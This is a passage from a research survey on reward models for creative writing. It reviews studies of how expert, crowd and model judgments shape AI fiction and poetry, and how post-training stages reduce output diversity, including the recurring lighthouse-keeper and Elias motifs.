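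The researchers tested the reward model on 4,729 judgments from five datasets, four of which they describe as expert data and one as crowd data. In Art or Artifice, experts ranked New Yorker stories against AI stories with the same premises. LAMP-test comes from the ranking exercise described above. Style Mimic pairs paragraphs by award-winning authors with imitations by MFA students, and Synthetic Mirror pairs published authors' paragraphs with AI versions of the same content. The crowd data comes from LM Arena, a website where the public votes on AI answers.

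In two of the four expert sets, Style Mimic and Synthetic Mirror, no expert compared the texts. The researchers assumed that the established author's text was better. These two sets contain 1,420 of the 4,729 judgments.

The table gives the percentage of judgments that each of four models matched. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o are general language models, and Pangram is a commercial detector of AI-written text. Random guessing would match 50%.

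| Dataset | Trained reward model | o3 | GPT-4o | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | 99.8 | 67.7 | 7.5 | 100.0 |
| Art or Artifice | 80.6 | 85.4 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| LAMP-test | 72.6 | 41.4 | 37.8 | 56.5 |
| Style Mimic | 67.3 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| LM Arena | 51.0 | 59.6 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Average | 74.3 | 64.3 | 40.9 | 65.0 |

Most general models of early 2025 did about as well as guessing or worse, though o3 was better. On Synthetic Mirror, GPT-4o preferred the AI version more than nine times in ten, and it had written some of those versions itself. Chakrabarty and colleagues give a similar example, using a paragraph by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux about a dinner in a restaurant in Tours and the resentment of people the staff treated with contempt. In a language model's version, the narrator announces "the precise moment when social class became visible to me", which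 the MFA writers would probably have marked as unnecessary exposition. Asked which was better, the model chose its own version and praised its emotional depth.

The trained model's average of 74 percent is less impressive than it seems, because a detector that only checks for signs of AI authorship reached 65 percent. Part of the test therefore measures whether a model can tell human prose from machine prose. Outside Synthetic Mirror, o3 matched or beat the trained model on every set except LAMP-test, which comes from the same corpus and pool of writers as the training data. The reward model clearly learned what these writers wanted from AI paragraphs, but there is much less evidence that it learned a more general standard of good writing.

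In a later experiment, the researchers used authors' reputations to set some of the training scores. They added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each assigned a score of 10, and 80 paragraphs that MFA students had published in magazines such as The Paris Review, each assigned a score of 7.5. The retrained model's median score was 8.9 for work by award-winning authors and ranged from 4.8 to 6.6 for language models' answers to short prompts. These results don't show whether the model recognized better writing or learned what prize-winning prose tends to look like.

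### Choosing among revisions

Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to imitate the whole editing process by finding a weak passage, rewriting it and inserting the new wording. For each of 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, the fine-tuned model produced 20 revisions. The researchers used the original reward model to score these revisions and select the highest-scoring one.

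Nine experienced writers from the mailing lists of leading MFA programs ranked that choice against the first draft and a revision picked at random. The average ranks were 1.58 for the reward model's choice, 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. Most of the improvement came from the selection, since the random revision ranked only slightly better than the draft. The writers agreed with the reward model on 66 percent of all pairs, and on 72.2 percent of pairs where its scores differed by more than one point.

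Agreement with an individual writer rose from 55 percent for score gaps of half a point or less to 80 percent for gaps above three points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of three points should mean 95 percent agreement. Using these scores directly in the formula for the optimum would therefore overstate how much the writers agree, and training would narrow the output more than their opinions justify, even at β = 1.

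Picking the best of 20 candidates can make an answer at most 20 times as likely, because the answer has to be among the 20 before it can be picked. Training on the reward has no such limit, and in the earlier example it multiplied the odds by about 22,000. But selection can still nearly eliminate a style. If 40 percent of candidates are melodramatic and every restrained one scores higher, a melodrama wins only when all 20 are melodramas, which happens about once in 90 million tries. The risk was smaller here because all the candidates were revisions of one draft and mostly kept its events.

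### Rewards from Reddit and from two languages

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) took their standard from ordinary readers. On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people post stories in response to a shared prompt, and other users vote for the ones they like. The team built 43,827 training pairs from these votes. Both stories in a pair had at least ten votes. The winner had clearly more votes even though it was posted later, so extra time couldn't explain its lead. The researchers also balanced the pairs by length, because longer stories had won about 65 percent of the time.

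A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these pairs predicted 78 percent of the votes on new stories, against 73 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model Fein and colleagues tested. When they read 50 pairs themselves, they noticed that the winners often had a surprising twist, a clever punchline or wordplay. These readers share a taste too, even though no profession teaches it. The reward model was less reliable on AI stories. When it picked the best and worst of a set of AI stories for each prompt, 46 crowd workers preferred the one it ranked best only 56.4 percent of the time.

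ByteDance's WritingPreferenceBench tests reward models in Chinese as well as English. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models write pieces in 51 genres, and 11 trained annotators scored them for creativity, style and emotional effect. The researchers removed pieces with factual or serious grammatical errors and kept 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in which at least two of three annotators preferred the same piece. Four standard reward models, which produce a score without explaining it, picked the preferred piece 52.7 percent of the time on average. The best model that wrote out its reasoning first reached 81.8 percent in English and 73.3 percent in Chinese.

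The 52.7 percent figure may be unreliable. Two of the four models have identical English scores in seven of the eight groups of genres, which looks like a copying error. One of those two is AceMath, a reward model for mathematics. Some of the large differences between genres may also be noise. AceMath scored 18.2 percent on Chinese poetry, but that category probably has only about eleven pairs, since nearly all the scores in it are multiples of one eleventh.

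The studies also have conflicting results on whether reasoning helps. In *LitBench*, training a judge to write out its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72 percent. One possible explanation is that Ying and colleagues' annotators scored against a written guide, whose criteria a model could spell out, whereas Reddit users vote without giving a reason. If so, a judge that reasons may be better at learning a profession's stated rules than its unstated taste.

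### Whether a standard carries over

The clearest test of transfer is in an appendix to *LitBench*, where Fein and colleagues ran their Reddit-trained model on the benchmark built around the MFA writers' edits. The model scored close to chance on LAMP-test (47.8 percent), Art or Artifice (47.2 percent) and Synthetic Mirror (50.2 percent). It did little better on LM Arena (53.8 percent), so a standard learned from one group of people did not transfer to another. But on Style Mimic it scored 66.8 percent, almost the same as the model trained on the writers' edits.

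Style Mimic is the only one of the five sets in which people wrote both texts. The Reddit model was trained only on stories written by people, so its failures on the other sets may reflect the lack of AI prose in its training as much as a difference in taste. It was also trained to judge whole stories, whereas LAMP contains single paragraphs. To isolate the effect of taste, researchers would need both groups to judge the same texts.

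*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected 10,920 judgments of human and AI text from 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers. When models imitated authors from a prompt alone, without fine-tuning on those authors' books, the MFA readers strongly preferred the human text. The general readers preferred the AI text for quality, with odds 1.82 times as high as for the human text. Reward models trained on the two groups' judgments of the same pairs would therefore have learned opposite preferences.

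The MFA readers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. Their kappa for writing quality was 0.41, against 0.08 for general readers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. If each option wins about half the time overall, two MFA readers would agree on about 70 percent of pairs and two general readers on about 54 percent. If each group also split equally sharply on every pair, the splits would be roughly 82 to 18 among MFA readers and 64 to 36 among general readers. With β = 0.5 and two answers that start out equally likely, a model trained on the MFA readers' choices would then produce the favorite about 95 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for one trained on the general readers' choices.

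The low agreement among general readers might come from careless judging or from real differences in taste that a single score would hide. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) found some structure behind such disagreements and identified two main types of reader. One type, largely lay readers, cared most about rich vocabulary, sentence complexity and readability.

There is less evidence on whether a standard carries over between languages. *Beyond Correctness* reports that its best model scored 8.5 points lower in Chinese than in English, while AceMath did better in Chinese. Ying and colleagues attribute such gaps to the models' training data and found no consistent pattern. The Chinese prompts also followed Chinese conventions, so the two sets of prompts differ in more than language. The study did not train a reward model on English writers' judgments and test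 it on Chinese readers' preferences, which would be needed to answer the question.

### Could expert taste add variety?

Expert rewards could make AI writing more varied if experts remove the phrases that every model overuses. LAMP offers some support for this. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15 percent of the AI paragraphs, and all three models overused the same expressions. When a paragraph contained a sequence such as "a mix of pride and" or "a sense of wonder and", the writers edited it 54 percent of the time. These writers may have a negative α, as defined in the last section, meaning that they mark text down for being predictable. Researchers could test this directly on LAMP by checking whether a base model assigns lower probability to the edited versions than to the originals.

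The alternatives to experts look worse on this point. General readers preferred AI text in the comparison above, and GPT-4o preferred it to work by published authors. But *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah, 2026), which followed two families of small models through post-training, qualifies the claim that model judges favor cliché. The stories the models wrote became more predictable, by 7 to 9 percent per token in one family and 24 to 25 percent in the other. Yet when the models judged pairs of stories, their preference for the more predictable one rose by less than one percentage point. Training made them more sensitive to story length and to the order in which the stories appeared. Model judges may therefore favor AI prose for reasons other than its predictability.

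Removing a shared cliché adds variety only if its replacements vary. In LAMP, one writer replaced "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words that floated between them" with a phrase about having time to think of what to say, then added that the character had not told the others her boyfriend was Black. When Chakrabarty and colleagues had language models do the editing, the models mostly replaced clichés with shorter, plainer wording and rarely added a telling detail. Those models dated from 2024 and worked from at most 25 examples, so newer ones may do better. But if a model learns to cut clichés more easily than to invent details, its prose could lose the old clichés and become uniformly plain.

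The standard also comes from a narrow group. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes 28 writers, 27 of them from MFA programs, as "the emerging literary elite whose professional judgment shapes contemporary publishing". The LAMP researchers recommend recruiting from other cultures and writing traditions, and critics of workshop teaching dispute some of its rules even for American fiction. This doesn't make the edits bad, and most readers would probably agree that the line about rain matching a heartbeat was unnecessary.

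### Training on the reward

Neither paper by Chakrabarty and colleagues shows whether their standard narrows what a model writes. The researchers counted repeated phrases in the AI paragraphs and the published originals, but not in the edited versions. They used the reward only to pick among revisions and never trained a model to maximize it. *LitBench* and *Beyond Correctness* test how well models judge writing, but don't train a model to write using those judgments either.

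Other researchers have trained writing models on such rewards. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) combined a reward model trained on hand-labeled writing preferences with separate rewards for other qualities, such as length. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trained the same starting model with each of two kinds of reward. The model's score on an in-house writing test rose from 3.31 to 3.69 with one and to 3.93 with the other.

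*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, is the closest case to a professional canon. It describes more than 4,000 pairs of stories judged by professional screenwriters, plus pairs on which several language models agreed. An appendix instead attributes the preference data to machine annotation, so the screenwriters' share is unclear. The paper's reward model generates reasoning before choosing, and it matched screenwriters' choices on 68.3 percent of 500 test pairs, compared with 54.1 percent for a standard Bradley-Terry model.

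Li and colleagues then trained a 72-billion-parameter story model on this reward. Human judges preferred its stories to those of the same model before reinforcement learning in 72.4 percent of comparisons, and to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1 percent. But the judges rated coherence, creativity and engagement one story at a time. Li and colleagues didn't measure how much the stories resembled one another, so a model that wrote the same excellent story for every similar request could have done just as well.

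Several papers consider variety, but with other kinds of reward. *RISE-RL* (2026) compares the diversity of a small model's creative writing before and after training on rubrics, using another language model's judgment rather than a count of distinct stories. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) makes diversity the main goal of training and treats quality as a minimum requirement. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards both quality and diversity, but adds the diversity bonus only when a reward model scores the answer above a threshold set for that prompt.

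The threshold prevents a model from earning the bonus with gibberish, but it also means that the quality reward helps determine which differences earn it. If developers based that reward on the standards of a literary school that dislikes melodrama, most melodramas would fall below the threshold and earn no bonus. Training would then encourage many kinds of restrained story, and a diversity score could rise while melodrama disappeared.

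## The stories and poems that models repeat

Several groups of researchers have counted how often finished assistants repeat themselves, though without tying any of the assistants to one school of writers.

### Elias and the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four assistants for a story without specifying what it should contain. The assistants were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each assistant received five wordings of the request, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each, for a total of 20,000 stories.

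A lighthouse appears in 51.2 percent of the stories and the word "keeper" in 48.1 percent. Claude gave 56 percent of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". A character called Elias appears in 26.5 percent of the stories, Mara in 16.7 percent and Elara in 13.1 percent. "Lighthouse", "keeper" and these three names are among the 11 most common names, places and professions, which Hamilton and Mimno identified using a statistical cutoff. The other six are clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. At least one of the 11 words appears in 88.3 percent of the stories.

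The paper's abstract reports little difference between models, but in its counts the most common character name varies by model. Elias occurs 10,752 times per million words in Gemini's stories and 9 times in Claude's. Mara appears mostly in GPT's stories and Elara mostly in OLMo's. Lighthouses recur in all four models' stories, so a user who switched models would probably get a hero with a different name in the same setting.

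Words picked for their frequency in AI stories will look rarer elsewhere, but selection can't explain a gap this large. Hamilton and Mimno also counted the words in 272,600 human stories from r/WritingPrompts. Added together, their counts for each word show that at most 1.4 percent of those stories contain any of the 11. However, the Reddit writers were answering prompts that suggested a subject. A fairer comparison would use people told only to "write a story".

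### Looking for the source

To test the simplest explanation, that models repeat their training data, Hamilton and Mimno checked 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021, then the public web text and post-training data used to train OLMo 3. They used a classifier to separate fiction from other text. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | AI stories | Published novels | Web fiction | Post-training fiction |
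|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| baker | 161 | 20 | 10.6 | 11.9 |

The three names are far more common in the post-training fiction than in novels, but nothing in the training data comes close to the rates in the AI stories. Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, only 3.8 percent contain any of the 11 words. The share rises from 3.0 percent in the SFT data to 8.0 percent in the preference (DPO) data and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement learning data. But the SFT set is so much larger that it still holds about 70 percent of the stories with these words.

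These counts support only the conclusion that a motif can dominate a model's output while being rare in all of its known training data. The arithmetic of optimization helps explain this. Suppose SFT left a model using one of the 11 words in 3 percent of its stories. At β = 0.1, if raters picked such stories 63 percent of the time, that would be enough to raise the share to 88 percent. A slight preference for gentle, tidy stories of the kind that often contain a lighthouse could produce this result, even if raters didn't care about lighthouses.

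Nobody has measured that preference, and Hamilton and Mimno offer a different conjecture. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about copyrighted characters, and some of it has adult content. Alignment may steer models away from both, which would leave the lighthouse stories as the safest examples to follow. They call this speculation and leave it to future work. Typicality bias alone would not predict these names, since they rarely appear in a base model's training data.

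The 3.8 percent may also be the wrong figure to compare with the output. Someone who asks for a story about a cartoon character gets that character, so fan fiction in the training data is a poor guide to how a model should answer a request that names no character. The lighthouse stories could make up a much larger share of the training data's answers to these open requests. Hamilton and Mimno found that the lighthouse stories were concentrated in generic fiction, which fits this explanation, but that the stories did not dominate any topic there.

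OLMo may also have learned to write about lighthouses from other models. Several of its post-training datasets have "r1" or "qwq" in their names, which appear to refer to reasoning models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. If those models wrote the stories, the lighthouse has an earlier origin that researchers can't trace from OLMo's data. The post-training data of the other three assistants is not public. Even for OLMo, researchers would have to retrain the model without the roughly 3,000 stories and see whether the lighthouses disappeared to establish the cause.

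### Names in four languages

In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) studied 20 models and found the same names in stories with more constraints. They collected 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German, some of them from tests of several remedies. Most of the stories had to include five given objects in a fixed order. Without any remedy, two characters drawn at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3 percent of the time on average, about as often as if the names had been chosen evenly from a list of 14.

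Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names that the models gave characters in each of the four languages. The models' top five overlapped with the top five in the birth records only in French, where Leo accounted for 16.6 percent of generated characters but 0.7 percent of births.

When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned each model's 20 most frequent names, the models developed new favorites. Google's Gemma used "Hemlock" 44 times. The researchers' figures show that the chance of a repeated name fell by more than three quarters, to 1.6 percent, although they write that the new names concentrate just as heavily. Still, the new favorites suggest that the models did not favor the original names solely because raters liked the name Elias.

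### A million poems

Poetry allows a more controlled test because researchers can fix the form and subject in advance. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects. They had 19 models each write a request for every combination, so that no single wording would shape the results. They then gave the requests to 16 models whose weights anyone can download and collected 1.13 million poems.

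The word "light" appears in more than 40 percent of each model's poems. When asked for a haiku about prison, OLMo began with "Cold stone walls confine" and Llama, from a different company, began with "Cold steel walls confine". When each word is counted only once per poem, the most common 1 percent of each model's content words make up 46 to 62 percent of word occurrences. The figure is 25 percent for 1,442 human-written poems from the Poetry Foundation.

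That comparison is unfair to the models in one respect. A larger collection contains more distinct words, mostly rare ones, so its top 1 percent includes more words and usually covers more of the text. Zipf's law is a common approximation in which the second most frequent word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Under this law, the top 1 percent would cover 53 percent of a text with 10,000 distinct words and 60 percent of one with 50,000. The difference in size probably explains some of the gap between models and poets, but not most of it. Drawing 1,442 poems from each model would show how much. Matthews and Hamilton also warn that the human collection has a different mix of forms and subjects, and that its poems are probably unusually accomplished.

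Beyond "light", the models have less in common. The Gemma 3 models use "plea" in 26 to 53 percent of their poems, while no other model uses it in more than 2 percent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B uses "quiet" in 66 percent of its poems. The Ministral models, from the French company Mistral, open 16.8 percent of their poems with "in twilight's hush". An average over all the models would hide these differences, and a reader who switched models would mostly get a different set of stock phrases.

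Each model also has many words it seldom uses. Even the model with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words in 9,817 different pairs, although the most common 1 percent of pairs supplied between 31 and 50 percent of each model's rhymes. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models can write varied verse but usually don't, as the formula for the optimum would suggest. This matters for designing a remedy, because a model that can still produce the rare words may not need to relearn them.

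### Likeness on everyday requests

*Artificial Hivemind* covers a wider range of chatbot requests. Its researchers collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations, 58 percent of them for creative content, and used 100 to compare models. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

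Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ, so these averages are less striking than they look. They also corrected the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, which described metaphors about time as forming two groups, one around a river and a smaller one around a weaver. When they had a language model label 2,150 of the original answers, a river appeared in 90.2 percent and weaving in 3.3 percent, with many other comparisons among the rest. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. The pattern is much like that of the poems, with one very common choice and many rare ones.

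Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories from 10 models with human stories from r/WritingPrompts, using the forum's prompts. Human judges and automatic methods assessed how similar the stories were, and the models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. The most advanced models in particular converged on a generic narrative that resembled individual human stories but lacked the range of the human stories as a group, so a reader who sees only one such story may find nothing wrong with it.

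*Artificial Hivemind* also tested whether reward models can recognize several good answers to an open-ended request. It collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs, then compared them with the scores of six reward models. On the full set of pairs, the rank correlation between a model's scores and the raters' average preference ranged from 0.05 to 0.40. On the 65 percent of pairs that divided the raters most, the best reward model's correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.17, and the correlation for GPT-4o, acting as a judge of overall quality, fell from 0.24 to 0.03.

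Some of that fall was inevitable. If raters split almost evenly, their average preference depends partly on which 25 people took part, so no score could predict it well. A better benchmark would be how accurately half the raters' preferences predict the other half's on the same pairs. The low correlations on the full set are harder to dismiss, because hard optimization magnifies any gap between two scores, even one that doesn't reflect what people prefer.

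### Whether a literary canon is behind the repetition

Lighthouse keepers are rare in published novels, so the models' use of them does not seem to reflect literary taste. The prose around them does not seem to reflect it either. In the story that Hamilton and Mimno reprint, the keeper tends a light that "pulsed in time with his own heartbeat". One of the MFA writers in the LAMP project had cut nearly the same image from a paragraph about rain.

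A canon includes rules of craft as well as published works. A model could follow a literary school's rules about plot and tone while writing about people and places that the school's members would never choose. Counting how often particular words appear would not reveal the school's influence.

Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, directly compared the structure of human and AI stories. They took 10,272 human stories from published anthologies, had a language model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five recent models to write stories from. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, then answered 304 questions about every story, such as how often it jumps in time. Even without the questions about style, a classifier separated human stories from AI ones with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 93.2 out of 100. The table shows how often some of the features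 appeared.

| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Protagonist's choice resolves the plot | 69% | 46% |
| Emotion conveyed through the body | 81% | 38% |
| Emotion named outright | 8% | 29% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 38% | 59% |

Explaining the theme goes against the taste of the MFA writers, who spent many of their edits removing exposition. But the models convey fear through a tight chest instead of the word "afraid" about twice as often as published authors do, and writing teachers call this "show, don't tell". A hero whose choice resolves a single clear plot would also satisfy many screenwriting manuals. Both features could come from a canon as handbooks teach it, a version that published writers follow much less strictly. A motif that is rare in novels may therefore still reflect a professional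 influence.

Russell and colleagues' study can't establish a link to one profession's standards, because it compared finished models without examining the rewards used to train them. The same features could come from ordinary raters who like clear stories. Models also generated the prompts and the answers to the 304 questions, although people who checked the answers largely agreed with them.

The tone of model-written stories does not seem to come from the most prestigious literary tradition. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model the openings of human stories and compared its continuations with the originals. The stories came from The New Yorker, a free self-publishing site, and a project in which 28 recruited writers developed stories in guided workshops. After post-training, the continuations were closer in style to the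 last two groups than to The New Yorker, and they contained less conflict and surprise and more neutral emotion. The similarity to the workshop stories is weak evidence of a workshop influence, because those stories closely resembled the self-published ones in style, which had not gone through an editor or teacher.

The repeated plots also vary by genre. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), a study of Chinese fiction, DeepSeek continued the same opening five times. Every version began with amnesia, escalated a conflict, gave the hero a new ability or distinguishing mark, and ended in a battle. The sample is small, but this plot is unlikely to have come from an American writing program.

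A reward based on professional edits might leave such plots untouched. Russell and colleagues had Gemini revise 278 of its own stories to remove the seven faults that the LAMP writers had identified, using examples of the writers' edits. Their classifier's score on these stories fell only from 95.5 to 93.9. A model made these revisions rather than the writers, but LAMP consists of single paragraphs, and a writer correcting one paragraph has little chance to object to a story's overall setting, such as a lighthouse.

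## Which stage of training removes variety

Counting how often lighthouses appear in an assistant's stories shows that it repeats itself, but not at which stage of training the repetition began. To find that stage, researchers take copies of the same model saved after each one, ask every copy for many answers to the same requests, and compare how varied the answers are.

### Early evidence against RLHF

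Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT and RLHF using LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta. They taught it to summarize Reddit posts through SFT, then trained it further with RLHF at β = 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they collected 16 summaries from each version. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike, both in wording and by an embedding measure. Its summaries of different posts were also more alike, but by a smaller margin. A third measure, based on how often answers imply or contradict each other, barely changed.

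The researchers also had the reward model pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model. Across posts, the selected summaries were at least as varied as the SFT model's ordinary ones, so the reward model's preferences alone did not explain the loss. But picking the best of 16 applies the reward much less strongly than training can.

When Kirk and colleagues raised β, the strength of the KL penalty, both the quality of the summaries and the variety of summaries for each post fell. According to the formula for the optimum, a stronger penalty should instead preserve variety by holding the model closer to its starting point. Perhaps the runs stopped well short of the optimum, but developers still cannot assume that a larger β will give them more variety.

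The study did not measure the base model's variety, so it could not detect any loss during SFT. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* examined each step of training and found that SFT and reward-based training had different effects on the range of next tokens a model considers and on the variety of its complete answers. This finding made it harder to attribute the loss of variety to RLHF alone.

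### Three training paths from one base model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) starts its comparison at the base model. It uses OLMo 3, whose developers publish its training data and a copy of the model from every stage. The 13 versions it tests have 7 billion parameters each and follow three training paths from the same base.

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. They go through SFT on about 2.3 million examples from two teacher models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct models answer directly and go through the same three stages, but their SFT examples come from more sources, including several GPT models. The RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

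Each model gave 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from arithmetic and code to summaries, contested questions and fiction. The table shows the percentage of the base model's variety that each stage removed or restored. Variety here means the average distance between the embeddings of the answers.

| Path | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
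| Think, all tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct, all tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero, all tasks | none | none | −7 | 93 |
| Think, fiction | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37 |
| Instruct, fiction | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37 |
| RL-Zero, fiction | none | none | 0 | 100 |

The Think and Instruct models were trained with the same methods in the same order but lost variety at different stages, so Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Two teacher models with related training produce only a small part of what a model could write, and a model that imitates them learns to stay within that part. DPO then had less variety to remove from the Think models. It removed about 10 percent of what remained after SFT, compared with 37 percent for the Instruct models. The preference pairs also differed, so SFT may not account for all of that gap.

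The comparison between few and many sources is confounded because the Instruct path's SFT starts from the Think model, which had already imitated the two teachers, rather than from the base model. Variety therefore fell by 62 percent and then partly recovered, leaving the 38 percent loss. The second round of SFT restored 71 percent of what the first had removed for news summaries, but only 12 percent for fiction, where the average distance between stories was 0.540 in the base model, 0.240 after the first round and 0.276 after the second. The researchers advise developers who value variety to imitate more teachers, but their results support this advice much less for fiction than for news summaries.

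SFT has no reward to maximize, so the mathematics of reward does not apply to it directly. But the teachers had already gone through their own post-training, so SFT may have copied a narrowness that another company's rewards had produced. In that case, the largest loss in the table would still come partly from rewards. Some of the teachers' influence may have come before SFT. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, the last phases of the base model's training included instruction data and reasoning written by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

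The rewards in RL-Zero training did not cover creative writing, so they did not favor one kind of story over another. The RL-Zero results therefore do not rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of lost variety. When Kirk and colleagues used rewards for summaries, the variety of the summaries fell. Among the RL-Zero models, variety also differed with the type of reward. One rewarded for following instructions kept 99 percent of the base model's variety on average, while one rewarded for code that passes its tests kept 88 percent.

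Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning first made the Think models' answers less varied. They made the models skip the reasoning and concluded that no variety returned, so the loss lay in the trained model itself. This is nearly right for fiction, where skipping the reasoning recovered about a seventh of the lost variety. But their detailed figures for summaries of Reddit posts contradict the conclusion. Without the reasoning, the average distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, although the summaries also became much worse.

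### Better stories of fewer kinds

The fiction results show most clearly what the models gained as they lost variety. By the Vendi score, the base model's 16 stories for a prompt amounted to 6.9 different stories on average. SFT reduced this to 2.9 on the Think path and 3.2 on the Instruct path, and both paths ended at 2.6. Yet a model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in 97.3 percent of comparisons. The RL-Zero models kept the equivalent of 6.7 to 7.0 different stories but won only 49 to 55 percent of their comparisons, so they wrote about as well as the base model. No model in the study had both the base model's variety and the finished models' quality.

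The researchers treat the judge's verdicts as supplementary evidence, since model judges are unreliable on creative work. The judge, GPT-4.1, also supplied some of the Instruct path's training examples, so it may have favored writing like its own. That bias can't fully explain the Instruct models' wins, because the Think models learned from other teacher models and won just as often.

Most of the improvement, like most of the loss of variety, came during SFT. After SFT alone, the models already beat the base model in 96.8 percent (Think) and 93.1 percent (Instruct) of comparisons. Beating a base model is too easy a test to show what the later stages added, but the Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate. If the formula holds for such one-sided results, the finished Instruct model would beat its SFT version about 73 percent of the time. The later stages also reduced its effective number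 of stories from 3.2 to 2.6. On the Think path, they reduced the number from 2.9 to 2.6, and the finished model's estimated win rate against its SFT version was only 54 percent.

Some of the base model's variety was not worth keeping. A measure of distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 in the base model to about 0.80 in the finished models, even though their stories became more similar in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues take this to mean that trained models express the same content in varied wording. The base model's low score also suggests that it often repeated itself within a story, which would help explain why it lost so many comparisons.

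In a study of a larger OLMo model, Li and colleagues found that the base version's continuations of New Yorker stories varied in style six times as much as the human originals. The figure fell to 0.84 times the human level after SFT and to about half after DPO, and stayed there after reinforcement learning. Most of the variety lost in SFT was therefore above the human level, and DPO accounted for most of the drop below it. The drop after SFT doesn't reflect training alone, however, because the base model received only the opening of the story, while the later versions were also told to continue it.

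The two studies disagree about which stage removes the most variety from fiction. When Li and colleagues compared five continuations of the same opening, SFT left 83 percent of the base model's stylistic variance, and the later stages reduced it to about 40 percent. Karouzos and colleagues found the larger loss at SFT. Their measure mainly captures a story's subject, whereas Li and colleagues measured style and supplied an opening that already fixed much of the subject. Imitating teachers may narrow the subjects of stories while preference learning narrows their style. Researchers could test this by applying both measures to the same stories.

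Li and colleagues also consider whether the flattening is just what a good editor does. The base model overdoes drama, with conflict in about 47 percent of its sentences, compared with 20 percent in the human stories and 7.5 percent in the finished model's. The researchers reject the comparison with editing, partly because they say training moved the model's emotional content farther from human writing. Their figures don't support this. The finished model is 12.5 percentage points from the human level on conflict, while the base model is about 27 points away. The finished model is also closer on surprise and about equally far off on neutral sentences.

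The evidence on style is stronger. On a measure of the distance between groups of stories, the human stories in The New Yorker differed sharply from the amateur ones, by as much as 0.61. After all the training stages, the model's continuations of stories from the different groups differed by at most 0.01. An editor at The New Yorker would not give its stories the same style as those on a free self-publishing site.

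### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

Some variety comes from mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the OLMo 3 base model was right only about half the time, so its answers differed partly because many were wrong in different ways. To separate the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among correct ones, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones.

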